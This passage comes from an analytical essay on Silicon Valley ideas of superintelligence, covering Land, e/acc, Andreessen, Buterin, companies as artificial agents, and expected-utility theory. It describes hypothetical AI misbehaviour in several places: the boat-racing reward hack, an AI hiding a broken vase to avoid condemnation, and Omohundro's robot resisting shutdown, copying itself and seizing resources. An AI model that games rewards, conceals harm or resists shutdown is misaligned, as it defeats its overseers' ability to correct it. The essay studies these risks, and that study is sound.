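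Novelists outside the industry had similar ideas. In *Colossus* (1966), the British writer D. F. Jones imagined an American defence computer that joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes control of the world. The story resembles the nuclear arms race more than it resembles Uber. The work of Stanisław Lem, who wrote in communist Poland, supports Chiang better. In his *Golem XIV*, a military supercomputer loses interest in strategy and lectures its makers on the shortcomings of human reason. This suggests that writers in other surroundings could imagine other motives, though Lem is only one novelist and an exceptional one.

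Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, point out that Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Jeff Bezos of Amazon all name Iain M. Banks among their favourite authors. Banks was a Scottish socialist, and in his Culture novels benevolent superintelligent Minds look after a civilisation that has abolished money. Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after vessels in the books. A favourite author reveals little about how someone runs a company, but this choice suggests that these men can imagine superintelligence as something other than a monopolist.

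### Thiel, Tallinn and Musk as patrons

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Peter Thiel, who made his fortune at the payments company PayPal, offered it $100,000 in matching funds in 2006, and his gifts later totaled more than $1 million. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, also became a large donor.

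Thiel, Tallinn and Musk all invested in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Musk told CNBC that year that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to earn a return. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped found.

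OpenAI began that December as a non-profit. Its announcement named Musk, Thiel and Altman among donors who had together committed $1 billion. But according to an account OpenAI published in 2024, during a dispute with Musk, he gave less than $45 million and the other donors gave somewhat more than $90 million.

Work on superintelligence began before rich men in Silicon Valley funded it, so it can't be explained simply as a theory they paid for because it flattered them. Yudkowsky was writing about the Singularity in 1996, ten years before Thiel's matching offer. Bostrom published a paper on when superintelligence might arrive in 1998, while he was at the London School of Economics. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Switzerland and finished it in 2008, before DeepMind existed. Public money also supported much of the technical work. Canada's government, for example,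 helped pay for research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, when few companies were interested in it.

Patrons may still have decided which ideas prospered. A donor can keep one research group going for ten years while a rival group closes. Introductions also matter. Legg and Hassabis met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran with Thiel's support. To show that donors also changed the content of the theory, a historian would need to find researchers who altered their conclusions after receiving a grant, or promising alternatives that were abandoned for lack of one.

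Thiel's money seems to have bought him little control over the institute he supported, which became the best-known source of warnings that superintelligence could kill everyone. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* reports that Thiel has since lectured on the Antichrist and argued that the real apocalyptic danger is the pursuit of safety, which could bring about an authoritarian world government.

### Nick Land and capital as an intelligence

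Some writers welcome the likeness between capitalism and superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, went further and treated them as the same thing. In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", reprinted in the collection *Fanged Noumena*, he wrote that the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity.

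Land explains the takeover with a comparison borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who took it from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith hypothesized that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to copy themselves and that they served as scaffolding for the carbon molecules that led to DNA. In this account, the molecules gradually took over the copying, and the crystals dropped out of the process. In Land's version, people play the role of the clay. Money spreads by giving them new wants, and markets replace custom, family and law, one after another, with things that have a price. Meanwhile, machines do more and more of the production and eventually of the decision-making.

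This theory is incompatible with Chiang's psychological account. Land dismissed greed as an obsolete category and thought that nothing could be more impersonal than a rich capitalist striving to double ten billion dollars. He saw such people as components that automatic finance was replacing. He also thought it senseless to try to rescue the economy from capital. Markets, he wrote, are the intelligence of the productive system, so removing them would be like removing a brain's cortex.

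Land developed the idea from the left-wing French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wrote in 1972 that the revolutionary path might be to go further with the movement of the market instead of resisting it. Land and his colleagues expected digital networks to dissolve governments, firms and individual identity. By the 2010s Land was blogging from Shanghai as a "neoreactionary", an opponent of democracy and progressive politics, and he blamed progressives for holding the process back. D'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land also promotes racial theories about differences between ethnic groups.

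Part of Land's story makes sense without supposing that anything comes from the future. Firms that reinvest in better machines tend to outgrow firms that do not, even if no one intends this. But Land claims more than this, and it is hard to know what evidence would count against him. In 1995 he told The Guardian to expect a really big upheaval the following year. The dotcom boom later turned to bust, and Facebook arrived. He now says he was right because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in a decentralised way that nobody designs in detail. Models do learn this way, but a few very large companies own the leading ones and decide what to train them for.

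*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a Lithuanian journal article on Land's idea of capital, argues that he describes real tendencies in capitalism but finds contradictions in his belief that capital can break free of human subjectivity. Much of the demand and ownership in today's economy is still human, and a price means little unless someone is willing to pay it.

d'Ancona thinks Land has great influence on the people building AI and jokes that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns *Fanged Noumena*. He does not offer any measure of this. When Compact asked Land himself about his influence in the industry, he said he had no idea and was not in regular contact with anyone there. The firmest evidence comes from two texts that acknowledge him by name.

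### Effective accelerationism's argument from physics

An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. He was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who later founded the computer-chip company Extropic. Its supporters want markets to develop AI as fast as possible. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive this position from thermodynamics in e/acc's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022. They credit Land with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

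Their argument starts with the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and disperse more of it. Life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps living things find more energy faster. People then form larger organisms, such as companies and states, which compete for resources in a capitalist economy. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. Regulators cannot understand such a complex system well enough to steer it, and when they try, they reduce the variety it needs to adapt. They conclude that people should stop interfering and follow "the will of the universe" towards a bigger and smarter civilisation.

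The physics does not carry this much weight. Beff Jezos and bayeslord appeal to a family of results about processes that produce entropy, which is roughly the dispersal of energy. One of them, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, can be written as

P(process) ÷ P(same process in reverse) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*)

where Δ*S* is the entropy produced and *k* is a very small constant. An egg that falls on the floor produces a lot of entropy, so we never see a broken one reassemble itself. The theorem compares a process with its own reversal. It does not say that of two different futures the one that disperses more energy is more likely, because that also depends on how easily matter can get to each of them. A dry log would release a great deal of energy by burning, yet it can lie in a shed for decades. And if someone does light it, the fire disperses energy very well without becoming any cleverer.

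They also cite Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, according to which average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. A simple version works for companies. Suppose that half of an industry, measured by size, stays the same size each year and the other half grows by 20 per cent. The industry's average growth factor is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. After a year the faster companies make up a larger share, and the average has risen by 0.01 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.009. The arithmetic is sound, but fitness here means only the ability to grow, so the result is the same whether the faster companies invented a vaccine or saved money by dumping waste into a river.

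Even if the universe did favour growth, nobody would be obliged to help it. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated this with a doctor who won't treat a patient's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that e/acc's supporters answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe. That reply undermines the movement, because nobody needs to campaign for an outcome that is certain. If the outcome is uncertain, we can ask whether we want it.

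Beff Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expect intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars. They dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, because they think conscious beings would outcompete them. But they do not explain why consciousness would help a machine gather energy. A company choosing between two equally capable systems would have no reason to pay extra for the one with feelings.

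### Andreessen's techno-capital machine

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He used Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of markets and technology, which he believes spirals upward forever. In his account, falling prices leave people with money to spend on new products, and making those products creates more jobs and inventions. He wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". His list of "patron saints" includes Hayek, Kurzweil, Land and Beff Jezos.

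Andreessen insists that the machine "serves us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. Land wrote in his 1994 essay *Meltdown* that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and in October 2025 he told Sobchak that acceleration "isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached" (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*). Andreessen borrowed Land's idea of the machine but drew the opposite conclusion about what it means for humans, with little argument for the change beyond the historical rise in living standards.

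Andreessen does not believe in Chiang's devil either. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that AI is a machine that people build, own and control, and that it has no more wish to kill us than a toaster has. In his picture, the economy has no limits and AI is one of its tools, whereas Musk and Yudkowsky fear an agent with goals of its own. Chiang treats Silicon Valley as though it had one picture of superintelligence, but Andreessen, one of its most enthusiastic defenders of unrestrained markets, rejects the frightening version outright.

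Andreessen argues that technology in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create. Nordhaus was estimating an average for the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century. Innovators kept so little largely because rivals copied them and drove prices down, so a company that nobody could copy could keep a much larger share. The average also doesn't show who received the other 98 per cent. Andreessen trusts markets to prevent monopolies, though Thiel advises founders to build them. Fortune (2023) noted that Andreessen wrote of an endless upward spiral without mentioning centuries of market crashes.

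### From price signals to a case against restraint

More, Beff Jezos and Andreessen all rely on the tin example or something close to it. They start from the claim that prices gather knowledge no official could collect, and they end by opposing most attempts to restrain markets. That claim is sound, and most economists would accept it. It is an argument against an official setting the price of every metal, but a much weaker one against general rules, because a government can ban lead in petrol without knowing any driver's plans. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that limits on working hours and bans on poisonous substances were fully compatible with competition.

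Prices also leave out harm to third parties. Suppose a factory can make a chemical for $80 and sell it for $100, while the fumes do $50 of damage to the neighbours. The owner makes $20 on each sale, but society is left $30 worse off. Economists call such damage an externality. In 1991 More recognised the problem and proposed property rights as the solution, so that the neighbours could make the polluter pay. That can work when there are a few neighbours and a court. Andreessen argues that technology cures environmental damage, and he names the precautionary principle, "risk management" and "existential risk" among the enemies of progress.

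A dangerous AI would be an extreme case of an externality. Imagine a company worth $500 billion that runs a 1 per cent risk of a disaster costing the world $50 trillion. The expected damage is $500 billion. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss in the market is only $5 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage. Property rights do not help much, because nobody could collect the rest, and after a big enough disaster there might be nobody to sue.

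Prices also don't settle whose wants should count. A market responds to people in proportion to what they can pay, so a rich man's sick dog may get better treatment than a poor man's sick child, even if every price is accurate. As More accepted, a market has no purpose of its own, which is a good reason not to treat its results as a goal. For a purpose, Beff Jezos and bayeslord offer the growth of civilisation, and Andreessen offers wants that never run out. A more careful defender of free markets could say that governments make mistakes too and often protect established companies. That is a serious argument, but it requires comparing what happens with and without particular rules, and neither the *Notes* nor the manifesto does this.

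### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that people usually die when it is delayed. But he thought AI was different from other inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours, and he took the possibility of human extinction seriously. He proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised" and "democratic".

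Buterin asks whether each technology makes attack or defence easier. He argues that where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, people can live freely without a strong ruler to protect them. He would therefore speed up work on clean indoor air, rapid vaccines, secure software and tools that help people check what they read. He does not expect the profit motive alone to favour these technologies. The tin example helps explain why. A company that cleans the air in a railway station cannot charge every passenger it protects from influenza, so the price of clean air understates its value.

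Sorting technologies in this way is hard. Software that finds security holes helps both the people who fix them and the people who break in, and who benefits more can depend on who gets it first. Someone also has to do the sorting, which brings back the question of authority that d/acc is meant to avoid. Buterin, himself one of Silicon Valley's believers in markets and fast progress, addressed some of this in a sequel in January 2025. He suggested making those who build, deploy or use AI legally liable for harm, which would put part of the missing cost back into the price. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

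### Accelerationists in politics

Andreessen has not softened his position, which now has powerful supporters. D'Ancona reports that he had a senior role on Donald Trump's transition team. In August 2025 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped launch Leading the Future, an election fund of more than $100 million that opposes what its backers see as excessive regulation of AI. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued a podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, again presenting the manifesto as a challenge to pessimism about technology.

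In the early 2010s, Land told his readers to give up on politics and look for an exit. Compact observes that the factions he then described on the online right, including religious conservatives, ethnic nationalists and "techno-commercialists", now resemble those around Trump, who came to power through the elections Land had dismissed. Land called this "a shock" and claimed no credit for foreseeing it.

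Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) attributes the politics of Thiel, Musk and Andreessen to their belief that their superior judgement lets them see through conventional opinion, an explanation that has little to do with Hayek. The essay grants that this attitude can pay extremely well in venture capital, which rewards being right when everybody else is wrong, but argues that voters tend to punish it. The attitude also fits badly with the theory of markets Andreessen professes. Hayek's case against planners was that no small group of clever people knows enough to direct a society, and More's Extropians had "no use" for control by self-proclaimed experts.

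## The company as an artificial agent

Nick Land thought of capital as an intelligence still assembling itself. A more sober version is that companies are already artificial intelligences. People construct them, the law lets them own property and sign contracts, and they can pursue goals that none of their members shares. Chiang drew on this idea when he described corporations as machines without insight. The idea is much older than the computer, and writers who use it disagree about whether a company has any intelligence of its own.

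### From Hobbes's artificial man to "slow AI"

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man. He reasoned that a watch has a kind of artificial life because it moves itself by springs and wheels. People can likewise combine into a giant that protects them, with magistrates as its joints and rewards and punishments as its nerves. Hobbes thought the giant's advantage over a single person was strength, and the political theorist David Runciman points out in *The Handover* (2023) that he never claimed it could think. Hobbes considered crowds and parliaments more foolish than their members, and he wanted a mechanism that would work even with a fool in charge.

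The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, extended the comparison to companies. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he classed corporations, armies and government bureaus as "machines of flesh and blood". He was more interested in their instructions than in their strength. Like the genie in a fairy tale, a machine, whether mechanical or made of people, may grant a wish in a form that the wisher never intended. He also observed that industrialists want governments to leave every new technology to whoever wishes to invest in it.

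The statistician Cosma Shalizi applied the idea to whole markets. In a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he proposed that the Singularity had already happened and that we call it the industrial revolution. It created markets and bureaucracies, which he described as vast information-processing networks that constantly expand. He called this tendency a "drive" because "purpose" sounded too human, and he denied that the networks were intelligent in the way we experience intelligence. His claim is therefore weaker than it looks, because a drive to expand can do great harm but doesn't include a plan for outwitting anyone who tries to stop it.

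The British science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) connected companies to the modern theory of dangerous AI in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig days after Chiang's essay appeared. He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and said they developed between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. He took from AI theory the concept of an instrumental goal, which is something that helps achieve almost any final goal. Whether a company brews beer or sells life insurance, it needs revenue as a mammal needs air. He described Tesla as a battery maximiser and thought Musk, who worried so much about paperclip maximisers, had failed to look at his own businesses.

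Stross said that real companies have several aims at once, including profit, expansion and whatever the person in charge wants. His admirers tend to drop this qualification. For example, *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, a blog post on AI and education, credits him with the view that a company has a single directive, to maximise shareholder value. One of his own figures is also evidence against this simpler view. The typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. A machine whose goal was its own survival should last longer, although shareholders may welcome a rival buying their company and closing it.

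The novelist Cory Doctorow, writing on the website Boing Boing that same week, agreed that companies were slow AIs and that their bosses were projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally run. But he disputed Stross's history. Stross blamed the decision to fund the web through advertising, which rewards whatever holds people's attention. Doctorow thought that if readers had paid small sums instead, the same companies would have optimised for extracting those payments. He blamed financial deregulation and the "lie" that directors have a legal duty to put profit before everything else. If directors have no such duty, the single-minded pursuit of profit is not built into companies, and laws and investors can strengthen or weaken it.

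By 2023 the best-known AIs were large language models, and AI researchers joked that a chatbot was a "shoggoth" behind a smiling mask, after the shapeless servants that rebel against their makers in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. The political scientist Henry Farrell and Shalizi replied in The Economist that people had lived among shoggoths for centuries (*Behold the AI shoggoth*, 2023). In a longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Farrell explained that all these shoggoths condense information and lose detail in the process. A price condenses scattered knowledge into one number, as in Hayek's tin example, an official category summarises a citizen's circumstances, and a language model summarises an enormous body of writing. In his view none of them is actually intelligent, and he concluded that we could stop fantasising about a future Singularity.

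The likeness alone is not enough to support that conclusion. A reader called Seth objected on the linguistics blog Language Log that markets and democracies would cease to exist if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear would carry on without us. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi adopted the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to library catalogues. That comparison suited the chatbots of 2023 better than it suits the agents of 2026. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) repeated that discussing such models as intelligent agents is misconceived. But a system that plans and acts can cause trouble whether or not we call it intelligent.

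Runciman avoids this problem by separating intelligence from agency, the ability to act in the world. States and companies outdo individuals mainly in how much they can do. He calls the change they caused the First Singularity and attributes it to how easily they can be copied. Much the same blueprint for a modern state has worked in Denmark and South Korea. He also stresses that states and companies came first, and that their money and power made AI possible. He therefore worries less about humans facing machines alone than about AI joining forces with these older artificial agents. A company can already hold a bank account, hire people and go to court, so an AI working for it would not have to gain those powers for itself.

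### An omitted cost

Most of these comparisons rely on the same mechanism, which doesn't depend on whether companies think. Nobody can instruct an organisation to do whatever is best for everyone, so it pursues a proxy objective, a measurable target such as profit that stands in for what people want. It will tend to sacrifice anything the target omits whenever doing so improves its score.

Consider a factory that sells its product for 10 a unit. Making *q* units costs *q*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the one before, and profit is

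10*q* − *q*²/2

Profit stops rising where its slope, 10 − *q*, reaches zero. The firm therefore makes 10 units and earns 50. Now suppose that each unit also does damage of 4 to people downstream, for which the firm doesn't pay. If buyers pay exactly what the product is worth to them, the net gain to society is

10*q* − *q*²/2 − 4*q* = 6*q* − *q*²/2

This is greatest at 6 units. By making 10, the firm adds 8 to its profit and 16 to the damage.

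An AI that runs the factory and receives the firm's profit as its reward will make the same error. Suppose it starts from nothing and learns by adjusting output in the direction that increases its reward, and that each step closes half the remaining distance to the best output.

| Stage of learning | Output | Reward (profit) | Damage | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 5 | 37.5 | 20 | 17.5 |
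| Second step | 7.5 | 46.9 | 30 | 16.9 |
| Third step | 8.75 | 49.2 | 35 | 14.2 |
| Eventually | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The first step helps everybody on balance. After that, the AI becomes worse for society as it gets better at its task, though it has no malice and its goal hasn't changed. A less capable system, or one that pursued its goal less aggressively, would have done less harm.

A charge of 4 per unit, whether as a tax on the firm or a penalty in the AI's reward, reduces output to 6. The charge need not be exact here, because the harm rises steadily with output. If an official or a programmer puts the damage at 3 per unit, output settles at 7 and society's net gain is 17.5, only 0.5 below the best possible. Ignoring the damage leaves the gain 8 below the best possible. But if the seventh unit poisoned the whole river, the same small mistake would be a disaster.

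The calculation doesn't depend on who performs it, so a company and an AI that omit the same thing go wrong in the same way. It doesn't show whether they omit the same things in practice, or how much damage each would do. Profit also often works as a proxy, because firms usually earn it by making things people want. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on the website Edge, calls corporations "sociopaths" but adds that they have been a great force for good.

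### What contracts leave out

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield worked out the parallel more formally in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They started from the economist's problem of a principal who hires an agent. Ideally, the principal would write a complete contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can do this. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

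A reward function, the rule that tells an AI how much each outcome is worth, has the same gaps. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system found that it could score highly by circling round a group of targets, and it never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of such failures to the causes of incomplete contracts:

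- People can't foresee every situation, whether they are drafting a contract or a reward.
- Covering more situations takes time and money, so they stop early.
- Some things resist being written down. A court can't enforce a term that it can't verify, and engineers can't reward a quality that they don't know how to make a machine learn.
- Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

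They conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them as contract lawyers do.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI and its designer can be in conflict, much like an employee and an employer. The AI gets the goal the designer wrote down, and wherever this differs from what the designer wanted, each can do better at the other's expense. They are replying to the objection that there should be no conflict to manage, because an AI gets its goal from its designer, while an employee arrives with interests of her own.

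Human contracts work despite their gaps because they have outside support. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. A vase stands in her path, and she walks round the vase even though her contract contains nothing about vases. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might dismiss her, and other people might hear about it and refuse to hire her. She might also feel guilty. A robot rewarded for moving boxes but not penalized for breaking vases would go straight into the vase.

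The same supports apply to the factory. The people downstream can sue, customers can go elsewhere, and a manager may be too ashamed to continue. Each restores some of the missing charge of 4. These supports are harder to apply to an AI. A fine can't deter a system whose objective has nothing to do with money, although it can deter the system's owner. A bad reputation matters only to a system that needs people's cooperation.

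Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think conscience has the most natural counterpart in AI. An AI could predict whether a community would condemn an action and count the predicted condemnation as a loss. A fixed list of values wouldn't be enough, because the right answer varies. If the boxes contain equipment for treating injured patients, the worker should perhaps break the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred. Language models can now often make such predictions, but the predictions restrain a system only if it has been trained to give them some weight. A system that counted only the condemnation it expected to receive could reduce its loss by hiding the pieces of the vase.

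### Yudkowsky's case that companies are not superintelligences

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, published on the AI theory reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a company's size helps with work that people can divide. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could. AI Impacts gives the example of a hospital, which treats more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. But if a company as large as Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player.

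If skill at Go follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 randomly chosen people will on average be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9, so hiring a hundred times as many people improves the best player by only about one standard deviation. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* therefore places companies closest to what Bostrom called collective superintelligence, though he reserved that term for hypothetical groups far more powerful than any that exist.

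Yudkowsky also doubts that a company reasons well as a whole, since outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one it is following. Few companies try to improve how they think, for example by letting staff bet on whether a project will finish on time, and he suspects that managers find the results of such bets embarrassing. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that companies are good at passing orders down a hierarchy but poor at passing information up.

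Finally, he argues that even a tobacco company consists of people, who would object to a plan that turned them into paperclips. Their own interests also restrain them. A manager who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive would risk prison, while the shareholders would get most of the benefit.

| | Company | Hypothetical superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works at the pace of human thought and meetings | Could think and act much faster than people can respond |
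| Copying | The legal form is easy to copy, but a skilled workforce is not | Could copy itself, skills included, wherever it found enough computing power |
| Coherence | Owners, managers and staff want different things | Its copies might all pursue one goal |
| Human staff | Can do little without people, who may refuse, resign or inform the police | Might need few people or none |
| Legal control | Courts can fine or dissolve it and imprison its managers | Courts can punish its owners but might be unable to stop the AI itself |

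The right-hand column describes a machine that nobody has built, and some of its entries are assumptions. Real AI systems may be as inconsistent as companies. The comparison also leaves out some ways AI is easier to control. Engineers can run the same system thousands of times in a test and change one detail each time, which no regulator can do with a company. An AI also cannot currently own a newspaper or donate to a politician in its own name.

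The differences between companies and AIs may also be temporary. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, and on that basis companies become faster and easier to copy with every task they automate. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined firms automating themselves entirely. Such a firm would keep its legal rights and gain several of an AI's advantages, but it would no longer have employees who might refuse an order. Yudkowsky's reassuring remarks about tobacco companies would then no longer apply to it.

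Yudkowsky identifies three misuses of the analogy. The first is calling companies superintelligences, which leads people to assume that the two are alike in every way that matters. The second is arguing that superintelligence is no more dangerous than a company, which treats a partial precedent as proof of safety. The third is saying that companies are the real danger, which changes the subject unless the speaker has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. He is right about the first two. The third charge is a little harsh, because someone can reasonably say that companies do more harm today without predicting anything about AI.

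### What the regulation of companies can teach

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, observes in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* that people who accept the analogy often split along political lines. Some decide that companies need much tighter control, while others point to the wealth companies have created and see no reason to fear AI. The analogy can't establish either view. We have survived companies partly because they are slow and depend on human staff, so their record doesn't show that a faster machine without staff would be harmless. These limits also mean that companies can share a flaw with an imagined AI without being equally dangerous. The history of companies is more useful as evidence about oversight.

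Some of that history is encouraging. Stross recalls that in the 1930s turn signals and brakes on all four wheels were optional on cars. Seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars in the 1970s had no crumple zones. Regulation made cars much safer without making their manufacturers less keen on profit. But the improvements took decades, during which governments could learn from one crash after another. They would have less opportunity to learn if an early failure of AI were catastrophic.

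Stross also describes two ways regulation fails. Regulators of a complicated industry need people who understand it, and most of those people have worked in it. His example is Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telecoms company Verizon, who headed the American communications regulator when it voted to drop rules against internet providers favouring some traffic. Rules can also come too late. A European Union requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies took effect in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. Both problems are likely to be worse for AI, where a few firms employ many of the experts and the technology changes within months.

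When an overseer can measure only part of a job, strongly rewarding that part can draw effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who used this idea to explain why a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair likewise encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. The same reasoning suggests that engineers should reward a self-driving car less for speed than they could, because courtesy to other drivers is much harder to measure.

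Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A board of directors that hears only what its managers choose to report has formal authority but little real authority. The same is true of people who can switch off an AI but can't tell what it is doing. Better information would help them, but Aghion and Tirole found that an agent has less reason to find things out if it expects a well-informed superior to overrule it.

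## The economic agent in theories of superintelligence, and tests on real systems

The AI in Musk's strawberry story never stops expanding. Even a factory whose owners ignore the damage it does downstream stops growing at some point, because each extra unit costs more to make than the last. Theorists of AI risk have an argument, much of it built from economics, for why the AI wouldn't stop. If the argument works, the AI's drive to expand follows from the relation between goals and means, and critics can't dismiss it as a reflection of the people who fear it. Researchers have also begun to give real AI systems a business to run and watch what they do.

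### Expected utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern wanted an exact account of choice under risk. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they assumed that a person's preferences meet a few conditions, which textbooks now usually give as four:

- Of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- If she prefers pears to apples and apples to plums, she prefers pears to plums.
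- If she ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- If she prefers a pear to an apple, she also prefers a 10 per cent chance of a pear to a 10 per cent chance of an apple, provided the other 90 per cent is the same in both gambles.

Someone who breaks the second condition can lose money indefinitely. Suppose she would pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an apple. After three swaps she has the apple she started with and three fewer pennies, and she would make the same swaps again.

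Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as though she had given each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum covers every possible outcome *o* of the action *a*. Suppose that her utility from an amount of money is its square root. A certain $400 is worth 20 to her, and a coin toss for $900 or nothing is worth 15, so she prefers the $400 even though the coin toss pays $450 on average. A person doesn't have to be selfish or care about money to have a utility function, so a nun who cares only about famine relief can have one.

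### Intelligence as a score

Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter used a similar agent to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they described it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which might be a maze, a board game or a stock market. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect, up to a maximum of 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Nobody can calculate K in general, so real tests can only approximate the formula.

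Legg and Hutter's formula comes close to what Chiang was complaining about. An agent would score lower if it questioned whether the reward was worth having and walked away, or if it collected a comfortable amount and stopped. The formula therefore treats restraint as a lack of intelligence. But it measures what an agent can do, and an agent able to earn a high score may not try to.

### From a chess robot to paperclips

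The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the forecast in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he imagined a robot built to play chess. He argued that without special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro argued that a machine able to redesign itself would remove circular preferences, because they waste resources, and so become a maximiser of expected utility. It would then protect its utility function. A chess-playing robot, for example, would resist being changed to prefer draughts, because it would then play less chess. It would also protect itself, since it can't play chess when switched off. Because every computation and movement takes space, time, matter and energy, the machine would seek more of them to better pursue almost any goal. Omohundro called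 these tendencies drives and said they would appear unless designers counteracted them. He borrowed openly from microeconomics, which he thought would describe such machines better than it describes people.

Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser in a 2003 paper, and in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he divided the theory into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a clever machine could still have a silly goal. Since this does not imply harm by itself, the forecast of harm depends on the second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with quite different final goals will share many intermediate goals. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would therefore compete with us for matter and energy, even without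 any hostility towards us.

### A thousand paperclips

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that asking for fewer paperclips would not solve the problem if the AI was still a maximiser.

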